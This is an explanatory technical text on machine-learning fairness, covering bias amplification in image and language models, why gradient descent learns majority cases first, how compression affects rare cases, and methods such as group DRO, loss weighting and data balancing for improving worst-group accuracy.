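Amplification in a generator is harder to establish, because its prompts may not resemble its training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared pictures from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, with its training pictures for 62 occupations. It measured skew as the distance from an even split between men and women. At first the generator seemed to amplify this skew by 12.57 points on average. For example, women appeared in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated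 ones.

Many captions, however, mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of female mechanics had a caption that gave their gender, compared with 30% of male mechanics. The prompts did not mention gender. Among engineers whose captions also left it out, 10% were women, the same share as in the generated pictures. When Seshadri and colleagues restricted the comparison to captions that resembled the prompts and did not mention gender, average amplification fell to 4.35 points. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, still uses the uncorrected figures, a fall from 25% to 10%, as its example of amplification.

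The amount of skew also depends on the settings people use to run a generator. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture emerges. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained diffusion models fixed and varied settings such as the number of steps and how strictly the picture must match the prompt. On small datasets with a known skew, the same model could reduce the skew under some settings and amplify it under others. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of lawyers shown as men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. Picture quality levelled off while the skew was still rising, so using fewer steps would have limited the skew with little loss of quality.

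For language models, the best evidence comes from OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training data. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared an early OLMo model with its training data for 220 occupations. In the data, only 28 of these occurred more often with female words than with male ones. The base model, before any fine-tuning, under-represented women slightly more than the data did. Fine-tuning on instructions reduced this under-representation.

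Each later stage of training made OLMo 3 more likely to write female characters. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had the 7-billion-parameter version write stories about workers in 15 occupations, without specifying the workers' gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences and 3.14 times after RLVR. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise a 50% share of female characters to 76%.

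The fine-tuning data do not explain this shift. They contain 7.7% more female words than male ones, but most of their mentions of these occupations are linked to men. The stereotypes also remained after the shift, with carpenters still the least likely to be women and secretaries the most. The base model received a different kind of prompt from the later versions, which may account for part of the first jump. The later versions shared a prompt, but the uncertainty ranges of their results overlap widely.

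"Amplification" describes such a change poorly, because more female characters would enlarge an existing skew for nurses but reduce one for mechanics. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found a similar pattern across several language models. Women made up more than 80% of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations, while men did so in only five. The study compared these results with popular stereotypes and labour statistics, so it measures skew but doesn't show whether the models enlarged a skew in their training data.

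### Hard cases

The most accurate rule can still amplify bias. If the painting photographs were so dark that they revealed only the person's gender, the most accurate rule would label every woman as painting and every man as not painting. It would be right 75% of the time, and its amplification score would be 0.25, the highest possible for this table. The rule may be acceptable for a single guess, but anyone who used its labels to count female painters would get 40 instead of 30.

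People can also disagree about whether the data are skewed at all. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, describe a firm that hires 50 of 200 male applicants and 25 of 100 female ones. These data are unbiased under Wang and Russakovsky's measure, because the hiring rate is 25% for both groups, but biased under the measure Tokas and colleagues propose, because the counts differ. Tokas and colleagues recommend Wang and Russakovsky's measure for hiring.

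A model that weakens a skew gets a negative score, as the networks did with faint group pictures. Subramonian and colleagues predict from theory that the same simple form of regression can amplify or weaken a skew, depending on the numbers of features and parameters relative to training examples. A negative score isn't always an improvement. If a model labels only 24 of the 40 women as painting, it must have missed at least six who were. But if the labels record unfair decisions, a developer may want the model to depart from them.

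The measures work worst when nobody has labelled the feature that causes the bias. Suppose half the photographs in a cooking set show women and half show men, but most of the people wearing hairnets are women. A model may learn to label anyone in a hairnet as a woman. If it labels 80% of the cooks as women, the changes are +0.30 for women and −0.30 for men. Neither gender goes with cooking more than chance, so the switch is 0 for both, the two changes cancel, and the directional score is zero.

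Tokas and colleagues observed this with real photographs in which they had balanced men and women for each labelled object. As they masked more of each person, the network relied more on unlabelled clues such as skis, while the directional score stayed at zero. Their alternative trains a second model to guess gender from the object labels. It compares how well this works for the first model's gender labels, $\Psi_M$, and for the true ones, $\Psi_D$:

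$$\text{DPA} = \frac{\Psi_M - \Psi_D}{\Psi_M + \Psi_D}.$$

If the guesses are right 80% of the time for the model's labels and 50% of the time for the true labels, the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.23. In the masking experiment, the score rose from 0.023 to 0.104.

DPA can pick up the effect of an unlabelled hairnet, but it still requires a gender label for each person. An operator who never recorded which ramps were icy can't calculate any of these scores for ice. Even with a record, a single icy run gives a failure rate of either 0% or 100%. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) handles such unstable estimates by excluding combinations of attributes that are too rare to measure reliably and giving larger groups more weight. This makes the score steadier, but rare cases then have little or no effect on it.

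## How gradient descent learns the majority first

Gradient descent usually fits the majority of the training data first and the minority later, so a developer who stops training when the average loss levels off may have a model that has not learned the minority at all.

### The first updates

Suppose the delivery robot gets a camera, and a network has to label each ramp as dry or icy from a photograph. The training set contains 60 dry ramps for every icy one. At the start, the network gives "dry" a probability of 0.5 on every photograph. The easiest way to lower the average loss is to raise that probability everywhere, which takes only one parameter, a number $b$ added to the score for "dry". With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for $b$ is

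$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p - \frac{60}{61},$$

where $p$ is the probability of "dry". At $p = 0.5$ the dry photographs contribute −0.492 to this gradient and the icy ones +0.008, so the first steps raise $b$. They go on raising it until $p$ is about 0.984. By then the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.08 and the network labels 98.4% of the photographs correctly. It also labels every icy ramp as dry, and the loss on an icy photograph has risen from 0.69 to 4.11. Changing $b$ can't improve the average any further, so from here the network has to use what is in the picture.

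A real network adjusts all its parameters at once, so the two phases overlap. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes the first phase exactly for simple linear networks. The optimal constant solution is the best output that ignores the input, here a probability of 0.984 for every ramp. Learning it early biases the network's predictions towards the majority class.

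The minority can get worse even while the average improves. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, call this the minority initial drop and derive the condition for avoiding it. Gradient descent steps against the sum of the two classes' gradients, $g_{\text{maj}}$ and $g_{\text{min}}$. A small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the minority's loss by roughly

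$$-\eta\, g_{\text{min}} \cdot (g_{\text{min}} + g_{\text{maj}}) = -\eta\,\|g_{\text{min}}\|^2\,(1 + C\cos\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the gradients and $C$ is the length of the majority's gradient divided by that of the minority's. If the lengths are equal, the minority's loss falls at any angle short of 180 degrees. If the majority's gradient is 60 times as long, the minority's loss falls only at angles below about 91 degrees. Almost any conflict between the classes then makes the minority worse.

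Francazi and colleagues trained a network on 60 majority examples for each minority one. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), it classified every majority example correctly and every minority example wrongly. When they rescaled the majority and minority gradients to the same length before adding them, the early drop in minority accuracy disappeared. After about 200 epochs, the network had passed the best result that ordinary gradient descent reached in 3,500. Both runs used the same data and network, so this is strong evidence that the unequal gradients caused the delay.

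Most training computes each gradient on a small random batch, which adds a second problem. A batch of 61 ramp photographs contains one icy ramp on average, and a single photograph is a poor guide to what would help on ice in general. Francazi and colleagues found that with small batches, equalising the gradients' lengths no longer prevented the drop, because the minority's gradient also pointed in an unreliable direction. They prevented it by filling every batch with equal numbers of examples from each class.

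The drop is common but not universal. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) trained networks on a range of imbalanced datasets, and the share of minority examples the networks recognised typically fell to zero before recovering. Imbalance had little effect on a few datasets, which fits the older view that it does no harm when the classes form well-separated clusters. The absolute number of minority examples also mattered, not just their share, and one difficult dataset had only seven.

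### A nearby solution that leaves out the minority

Bachoc and colleagues explain the delay through the geometry of the loss. They split the total loss into a majority part and a minority part, $L = L_1 + L_0$. Each part is divided by the total number of examples, so $L_0$ is small when the minority is small. Training on all the data settles at the full-data solution, where the gradient of $L$ is zero, while training on the majority alone settles at the majority-only solution, where the gradient of $L_1$ is zero.

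Their main theorem shows that, when the minority loss is small enough, these solutions come in pairs, and that the distance between the two members of a pair is at most

$$\frac{4\tau}{\delta}.$$

Here $\tau$ is an upper limit on the slope and curvature of the minority loss, and $\delta$ is a lower limit on how sharply the majority loss curves near its solutions. If the majority loss forms a steep-sided valley, adding the minority loss's slight slope barely moves the valley's lowest point.

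For the robot with a single speed for all ramps, the loss was $0.999(w-10)^2 + 0.001(w-2)^2$, so the majority-only solution is 10 km/h and the full-data solution is 9.992 km/h. For speeds between 0 and 20 km/h, $\tau$ is 0.036 and $\delta$ is 1.998, so the theorem bounds the distance between the two solutions at 0.072 km/h. The actual distance is 0.008 km/h.

Bachoc and colleagues then compare training on the whole dataset with training on the majority alone. In what they call the majority-training zone, a small step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority loss. Outside this zone, lowering the total loss never lowers the majority loss, so the improvement has to come from the minority. They prove that the region outside the zone lies within $2\tau/\delta$ of the majority-only solutions, so it is tiny when the minority is small. For the robot, this region is the strip between 9.992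 and 10 km/h. At any other speed, training on all ramps moves the robot in the same direction as training on dry ramps alone. If it starts at 5 km/h, each training step that raises its speed makes it worse on ice.

Crossing the last short stretch can take a long time because the gradients there are so small. If the robot starts at 15 km/h with a learning rate of 0.01, it needs about 320 steps to slow down to 10 km/h. It then needs about 230 more to cover 99% of the remaining 0.008 km/h. Bachoc and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this second stage,

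$$\text{extra time} \ge \frac{1}{\Lambda}\,\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon},$$

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, $\Lambda$ is the greatest curvature of the total loss, and $\epsilon$ is the share of the gap that may remain.

This bound is weaker than it may look, because it does not depend on the size of the minority and would apply equally to shrinking any other gap by the same proportion. The minority's size does affect the time needed to reach the majority-only solution, but only logarithmically. In a toy example with a learning rate of 0.01, that stage takes about 525 steps when the minority has 1% of the majority's weight and 759 steps when it has 0.1%. The bound also assumes an unlucky run that passes straight through the majority-only solution. The evidence for long delays therefore comes mainly from experiments.

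### How long the minority waits

In one of these experiments, Bachoc and colleagues took the cars and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and removed cars until they made up about 3% of the data. They first trained ResNet-18, a common image network, only on the loss from the trucks, the majority class. They then switched to the full loss and continued training until the network reached the paired full-data solution. This second stage took 469 epochs on average over 30 runs, although the two solutions were only about 0.6% of the parameter vector's length apart.

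Training normally starts from random parameters, which usually works better. From such a start, the network needed about 140 epochs to label 99% of the training cars correctly, compared with 600 from an unlucky start. But a developer who watched only overall accuracy would have stopped when it passed 99%, at about 100 epochs, with a much higher loss on cars.

In a larger test, Bachoc and colleagues kept all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and cut one of them from 5,000 images to as few as 50. With 50 images, ResNet-18's accuracy on the rare class stayed near zero for about 60 epochs. They measured the delay as the extra training the rare class needed to reach 90% accuracy, as a percentage of the time overall accuracy took to reach 90%. If overall accuracy reaches 90% at epoch 20 and the rare class does at epoch 60, the delay is 200%.

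| Network | Parameters | Extra training, 50 images | 500 images | 1,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.5 million | 450% | 275% | 166% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 292% | 164% | 113% |
| VGG19 | 20 million | 280% | 152% | 112% |
| ResNet-101 | 42 million | 145% | 90% | 64% |

With 4,000 images in the smaller class, the delay disappeared for every network, so it was not simply a property of that class. The size of the delay depends on the accuracy threshold; at 99%, ResNet-18 needed 61% extra training with 50 images in the smaller class, instead of 292%. The delay also occurred with AdamW, a popular variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, and was 465% for the same network.

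The delay also appeared in datasets that were already imbalanced. In a set of satellite pictures of rivers and highways, about 3% were unusually blue, and a network needed 45% more training to reach 90% accuracy on them. In United States census records, where the task was to predict who had a high income, women with high incomes were also about 3% of the data, and reaching the same accuracy on them took 416% more training. The correct answer for every woman in that group was "high income", so the group may have been difficult as well as rare.

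### Groups of equal size

A class that is easier to learn could dominate the updates in the same way, even when the classes are balanced. Francazi and colleagues point out that the ratio of gradient lengths, $C$, governs the early dynamics, and that the number of examples is only one influence on $C$.

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, tested this on two equal-sized groups of images. The easy group contained flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group contained medium-sized mammals and carnivores. A single network had to separate flowers and one of the hard classes from aquatic mammals and the other hard class, so knowing an image's group did not help predict the right answer.

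The study compared the gap in test accuracy between the two groups under joint training with the gap under separate training. If separate models score 95% and 85%, and a joint model scores 94% and 82%, the gap grows from 10 points to 12, and the amplification factor, the ratio of the joint gap to the separate one, is 1.2. The jointly trained network learned the easy group faster. It eventually fitted every training picture in both groups, but the gap on test pictures remained larger than under separate training.

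Across 30 such tasks, ResNet-18 had a factor of 1.19 (± 0.12). LeNet, a much smaller and older network, had a factor of 0.84, so joint training narrowed its gap. The simpler networks also performed poorly overall, perhaps because they couldn't learn either group well. ResNet-18's factor peaked early in training and then fell to a little over 1, so stopping early would have made the disparity worse.

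Bell and Sagun found a less regular pattern in photographs of people. They trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from the FairFace photographs, with the same number of pictures and the same mix of ages in every racial category. The network was less accurate on faces that annotators had labelled as Black than on most other groups, and joint training widened all but one of those gaps. However, joint training narrowed every gap between faces labelled as white and the other groups. In a similar test on photographs of household objects, it widened the gap between the poorest quarter of homes and each of the other quarters. These mixed results make it hard to predict which group will lose from joint training.

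Subramonian and colleagues study the same ratio of gaps in theory, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large parameters. They vary model size by changing the width of a random layer that the inputs pass through, and they simulate longer training by weakening the penalty. After very short training the ratio is about 1. As training continues, it generally rises above 1 and then levels off in models with more parameters than training examples, and generally falls below 1 in models with fewer. When the numbers of parameters and examples are close, the ratio can fall first and rise later, so some intermediate training time may be best.

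This partly conflicts with Bell and Sagun, whose large network amplified the gap most at the start of training. Making ResNet-18 wider also lowered its amplification factor almost to 1, whereas the theory predicts that large models can amplify the gap strongly when the data have about as many features as examples. The experiment is better evidence for image networks because the theory covers only linear models with roughly normally distributed inputs. The theory does show that the gap doesn't always peak early, so developers should measure it during training instead of assuming that it shrinks.

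### Do longer training and larger models cure the problem?

To address the delay in learning the minority, Bachoc and colleagues recommend training for longer and using a network that learns it sooner. Their largest network had the shortest delay. But they measured the delay by accuracy on the training data, and a model can fit every rare example it was trained on and still fail on new ones.

The researchers also trained XGBoost, which adds decision trees one after another, on the census records. As it added trees, accuracy on high-income women rose from 55% to 85% in the training set. In the test set, accuracy on this group rose from 53% to 60% in the first stage and then stayed there. Overall test accuracy fell slightly, from 86.8% to 85.8%.

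Larger networks can make more errors on rare groups. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied only the width of networks trained on the celebrity photographs, in which few of the blond people are men. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of the training examples and 25.6% of the test examples in its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit the whole training set had worst-group test errors above 60%. Their average test error was lower than the narrow network's, so a developer choosing by the average would have picked a wide one. On the waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6% for a model that did not fit all the training data and 42.4% for models that did.

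These models were trained on an objective that gave more weight to small groups. Ordinary training, which minimises the plain average loss, gave high worst-group error at every model size. The experiment shows that a large model can cancel the benefit of extra weight, because once a model fits every example, multiplying the loss on some of them changes little.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising as few examples as possible. Suppose 1,000 bird photographs include 50 with misleading backgrounds, such as waterbirds on land, and 100 in which the bird's shape is unclear. A model that classifies by background has to memorise the 50, while one that classifies by shape has to memorise the 100. Using the background takes less memorising and fits the training set perfectly, but the model then misclassifies new waterbirds photographed on land.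 A small model can't memorise the 50 exceptions, so if they are given extra weight in training, it has to learn the shape.

With a simple linear model, a sufficiently large version is provably wrong on at least two thirds of the worst group's test cases if the minority is at most one example in 2,001 and the misleading feature is much clearer than the real one. A small version trained with extra weight on the minority can keep the error on that group below a quarter.

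The same explanation predicts when larger models should help, and simulations by Sagawa and colleagues support it. The largest models had the lowest worst-group error when the groups were equal in size or when noise replaced the misleading feature. The researchers also discarded celebrity photographs until all groups were equal in size, which left only 3.4% of the data. A wide network trained on the remaining photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The explanation also fits Bell and Sagun's finding that extra width reduced amplification, since their groups were balanced and had no misleading feature.

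Feldman's work on rare subpopulations showed that memorising single examples helps when similar cases turn up later. It doesn't help much when the model memorises an example as an exception to a rule that fails for the whole group. Longer training and larger models usually help the model reach high training accuracy on the minority, but whether they improve test accuracy on the minority depends on what the model learns from the majority.

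### What compression removes

Developers often shrink a trained model to make it run faster or fit on a laptop. Pruning deletes parameters that seem to contribute little, and quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. Either can undo what the model learned about rare cases without much effect on its average performance.

Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, introduced a way to find the affected images. They trained a group of ordinary networks and a group of pruned ones, then compared the label each group gave most often to each image. If most ordinary networks label a picture "spoon" and most pruned ones label it "fork", the picture is a pruning identified exemplar. The method doesn't require knowing the correct label. The pruned networks had about the same overall accuracy as the ordinary ones but disagreed with them on a small set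 of images, in which uncommon kinds of example were over-represented.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) looked for a similar effect in 27 quantised language models, using 429 rare English words such as "pusillanimous". Each model had to write sentences containing each word and, separately, define it. At the strongest compression, about 2.6 bits per parameter instead of the usual 16, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than before. They usually still used the words in fluent sentences. Before compression, one model correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. Afterwards, it wrote that the word was not recognised English, yet used it in a sentence about friends who "decided to take a dirge through Europe".

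Rarity itself seems to matter, not just the difficulty of writing definitions. In all eight models below 2 billion parameters, rare words lost more than a control set of common words, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Most models above about 3 billion parameters kept their definitions. In the Qwen2.5 family, the loss was 66.6% at 1.5 billion parameters and 3.6% at 7 billion. A common 4-bit format did not measurably harm any model with at least 1 billion parameters.

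The usual check on a compressed model is perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. In Singh and colleagues' tests, perplexity rose by similar amounts in two models, 47.6% and 44.7%, but the first lost 43.6% of its definitions and the second only 3.6%.

Larger models tested on facts show a different pattern. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and asked them about well-known and obscure subjects. The models remained most accurate on popular facts until they collapsed, but they lost a larger share of their accuracy on those facts than on obscure ones. On one set of questions, a mild form of pruning turned 19% of correct answers about obscure subjects into wrong ones, compared with 38% to 40% for the better-known groups. On a second set of questions,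 the order was less consistent.

This is evidence against the idea that compression always removes rare knowledge first. The two studies differ in model size and in how they define rarity. Wu and colleagues used the popularity of a subject instead of the frequency of a word. Some of the correct answers about obscure subjects may also have been good guesses, which compression would be less likely to remove than stored facts.

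Results across languages are also mixed. *UniComp* (2026) found that one quantised Llama model kept 99.9% of its original performance on knowledge tests but 90.1% on multilingual ones. After pruning, the figures were 83.7% and 68.2%. The main divide was between English and other languages, since the extra loss did not consistently fall on the languages with the least training data.

An average can also stay stable while individual results change in both directions. Wu and colleagues found that even mild compression turned 22% to 35% of previously correct answers into wrong ones, although overall accuracy changed little. In a test of gender stereotypes, one form of quantisation raised the model's preference for the stereotyped answer by about 6 percentage points on examples about men and lowered it by about 4 on examples about women, while the overall score barely changed.

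## Training for the worst group instead of the average

Developers who know which cases are rare can give them more weight in training by changing either the data or the objective. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on classifiers, where every example has a correct label and often belongs to a known group.

### Loss weights and balanced sampling

Suppose the training set for the delivery robot's camera network has 6,000 photographs of dry ramps and 100 of icy ones. Subsampling keeps 100 of each and discards the rest. Oversampling keeps every photograph but draws dry and icy ramps equally often, so each icy photograph is drawn 60 times as often as each dry one. Loss weighting leaves the sampling unchanged and multiplies the loss on each icy photograph by 60. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) notes that oversampling and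 loss weighting are equivalent on average.

In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Dong and Zhong (2026) tried loss weights on the harder problem of identifying cell types from gene activity. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on three datasets with six loss functions. On a multiple sclerosis dataset, weighting each type by the inverse of its frequency raised recall on rare types (the share of those cells that the model identified) from 59.6% to 68.7%. On another dataset the gain was only 2.4 points. Changing the loss helped most for types with few training cells, and the number of training cells predicted the gain better than a type's share of the data did. Four rare types scored close to zero under every loss.

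### Logit adjustment

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. Logit adjustment, from Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, shifts these scores to offset class frequency. The version applied after training replaces the logit $z_c$ of class $c$ with

$$z_c - \tau \log \pi_c,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the class's share of the training data and $\tau$ sets the strength. The logarithm of a small share is a large negative number, so rare classes gain the most.

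Suppose a network trained on 60 dry ramps for every icy one gives a new photograph a 10% probability of ice. With $\tau = 1$, the adjustment divides each probability by the class's share of the training data, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The division gives 0.1 × 61 = 6.1 for ice and 0.9 × 61/60 = 0.915 for dry, so the adjusted probability of ice is 87% and the label changes from "dry" to "ice". With $\tau = 0.5$, the adjusted probability of ice is 46% and the label stays "dry".

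Developers can also build the shift into training by adding $\beta \log N_c$ to each logit inside the loss, where $N_c$ is the number of training examples in the class. Rare classes get a smaller addition, so the network has to score them higher itself to reach the same loss. In theory, with unlimited data, $\beta = 1$ minimises the error averaged over classes. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that other values of $\beta$ gave higher average recall on most of the datasets tested.

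Logit adjustment can also cause more false alarms. In Dong and Zhong's experiments, it raised recall on rare cell types but had the lowest precision of the six loss functions, meaning that a larger share of the cells it assigned to rare types belonged elsewhere. Whether the higher recall justifies the false alarms depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which the formula leaves out. With $\tau = 1$ and two classes, the robot treats a ramp as icy when the probability of ice exceeds 1/61, or 1.6%. In the earlier table of losses, a fall lost 495 minutes more than a crawl on ice, and a needless crawl lost 1 minute, so crawling is the better choice as soon as the probability exceeds 1/496, or 0.2%.

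### Group DRO

Loss weights and logit adjustment fix the balance between groups in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts it during training, according to which group has the highest loss. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the largest possible weighted average puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues alternate between two updates, shown here for the case where every group's loss is known exactly:

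$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta_q L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta_q L_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta).$$

In the example of the robot with a single speed for all ramps, the speed is currently 9 km/h, ordinary and icy ramps have equal weights, $\eta_q = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$.

| | Ordinary ramps | Icy ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 9 km/h | (9 − 10)² = 1 | (9 − 2)² = 49 |
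| Old weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Multiplier | $e^{0.01}$ = 1.010 | $e^{0.49}$ = 1.632 |
| New weight | 0.382 | 0.618 |
| Gradient | −2 | +14 |

The weighted gradient is 0.382 × (−2) + 0.618 × 14 = 7.88, so the speed falls to 8.21 km/h. A step on the plain average from the same point would have raised it to 9.20 km/h. The worst-group loss is lowest at 6 km/h, where both losses are 16.

Equal weights also give 6 km/h, but only because the two losses are equally steep. If the loss on ice were four times as large, $4(w-2)^2$, equal weights would give 3.6 km/h and a loss of 41 on ordinary ramps. Group DRO would give 4.67 km/h and a loss of 28.4 on both. Fixed weights of two thirds on ordinary ramps and one third on ice would give the same speed, but a developer would have to solve the DRO problem to find them. Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights always exist when the losses are convex (bowl-shaped).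 For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they give an example in which no weights work.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset, described earlier, by pasting cut-out birds onto scenes of land or water. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network can label 95% of these pictures correctly from the background alone. In CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs, a network can similarly use gender as a shortcut for predicting hair colour. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, on both datasets, and the table gives test accuracy in per cent.

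| Training | Objective | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Average loss | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | Average loss | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | Group DRO | 96.6 | 84.6 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
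| Stopped early | Average loss | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 |
| Stopped early | Group DRO | 93.2 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

Under standard training, the networks fitted practically every photograph with either objective. The worst group's training loss was therefore close to zero, and group DRO had little to improve. With a strong penalty or an early stop, the networks could no longer fit every photograph, and the objective determined which ones they fitted poorly. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO needs such limits on fitting in large networks. Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there by 17 points even under standard training.

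The rows with restraints also exaggerate the benefit, because the same restraints badly hurt the networks trained on average loss. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, tuning each method separately, and added a third method that samples every group equally often. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for average loss, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Equal sampling alone achieved 24.3 of the 27.7 points that group DRO gained over average loss on Waterbirds, and 35.5 of the 41.1 on CelebA.

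The tuned DRO networks could also be trained with a correction for group size. Networks tend to do much worse on new examples from a small group than on its training examples, so the correction adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Under the strong penalty, the correction raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

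### Why loss weights fade

Loss weights have the same problem in a network that can fit all its training data. For *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly affected how often a network classified pictures as dogs early in training, but had almost no effect after 1,000 epochs.

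Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss on all of them at once by making its scores more extreme, so it no longer has to trade one class against the other. In the theory of simple linear networks trained with cross-entropy loss, the boundary between two separable classes moves towards the position farthest from the nearest examples on either side. That position depends on where the examples lie, and weighting or repeating an example doesn't change it. Xu, Ye and Ruan later formalised this explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

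The finding has limits. Byrd and Lipton restored some of the weights' effect with a penalty on large parameters, but not with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Subsampling a class had a lasting effect. Dong and Zhong's loss weights helped after at most 15 epochs, with the best version picked on separate validation data. Byrd and Lipton also found that weights work in short training. A developer who uses loss weights should therefore treat training length and the penalty as part of the method.

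### How much simple balancing achieves

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared seven methods on four benchmarks in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). They ran each method five times with each of 50 random combinations of settings. Worst-group accuracy averaged 80.5% for group DRO, 78.8% for subsampling every group to the size of the smallest, and 73.5% for training on average loss. Finding the best model took about a seventh as long with subsampling as with group DRO.

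Group DRO's lead came mainly from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and no other method reached 70%. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue to contradiction. On Waterbirds, subsampling scored 89.1% and group DRO 87.1%, a difference within the noise.

Discarding most of the data can reduce error on the worst group. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers an explanation for simple classifiers when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common. A larger group then contains more extreme examples, which can pull the classifier's boundary towards a solution that relies on the misleading feature. Cutting all groups to the same size removes that imbalance.

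In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, training on average loss reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 63.7% in Sagawa and colleagues' tuned comparison, even though both teams chose their models by the worst group's validation accuracy. The gap suggests that part of the advantage earlier work found for worst-group training came from a weaker baseline.

### Working without group labels

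All the group-based methods so far need someone to label which group each training example belongs to. Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't need these labels in training. It first trains a network briefly on average loss and collects the examples the network gets wrong. At this stage the network tends to rely on the easy clue, so on Waterbirds these should mostly be birds on the unusual background. JTT then trains a second network on a dataset that repeats each of these examples many times, for example 50. In Idrissi and colleagues' tests, JTT averaged 74.1%, hardly better than training on average loss.

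Another approach, last-layer retraining, freezes all of the first network except its final layer, which turns the network's features into scores, and refits that layer on separate data. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does this using data with equal numbers of examples from each group. It works if the network has learned to recognise the shape of a bird but gives too much weight to the background when it scores the classes. It takes little compute because it refits only one layer.

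Some researchers had found that retraining helped even when the second dataset seemed as unbalanced as the first. To find out why, Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages. Retraining brought large gains only when the second dataset was better balanced than the first. The methods behind the apparent exceptions balanced the data indirectly. For example, automatic feature reweighting (AFR) multiplies the weight of each example by $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the first network's probability for the right answer. With $\gamma = 4$, an example at $p = 0.1$ gets 24.5 times the weight of one at $p = 0.9$, which favours minority examples without having to identify them.

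*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) points out that last-layer retraining fails completely if the original network never learned the relevant features, as can happen when a group is missing from the training data. Retraining the last layer on balanced data is therefore a useful way to diagnose poor performance on a rare group. If performance recovers, the network had already learned the relevant features, but its original last layer used them badly. If it doesn't, the developer probably needs better features or more examples.

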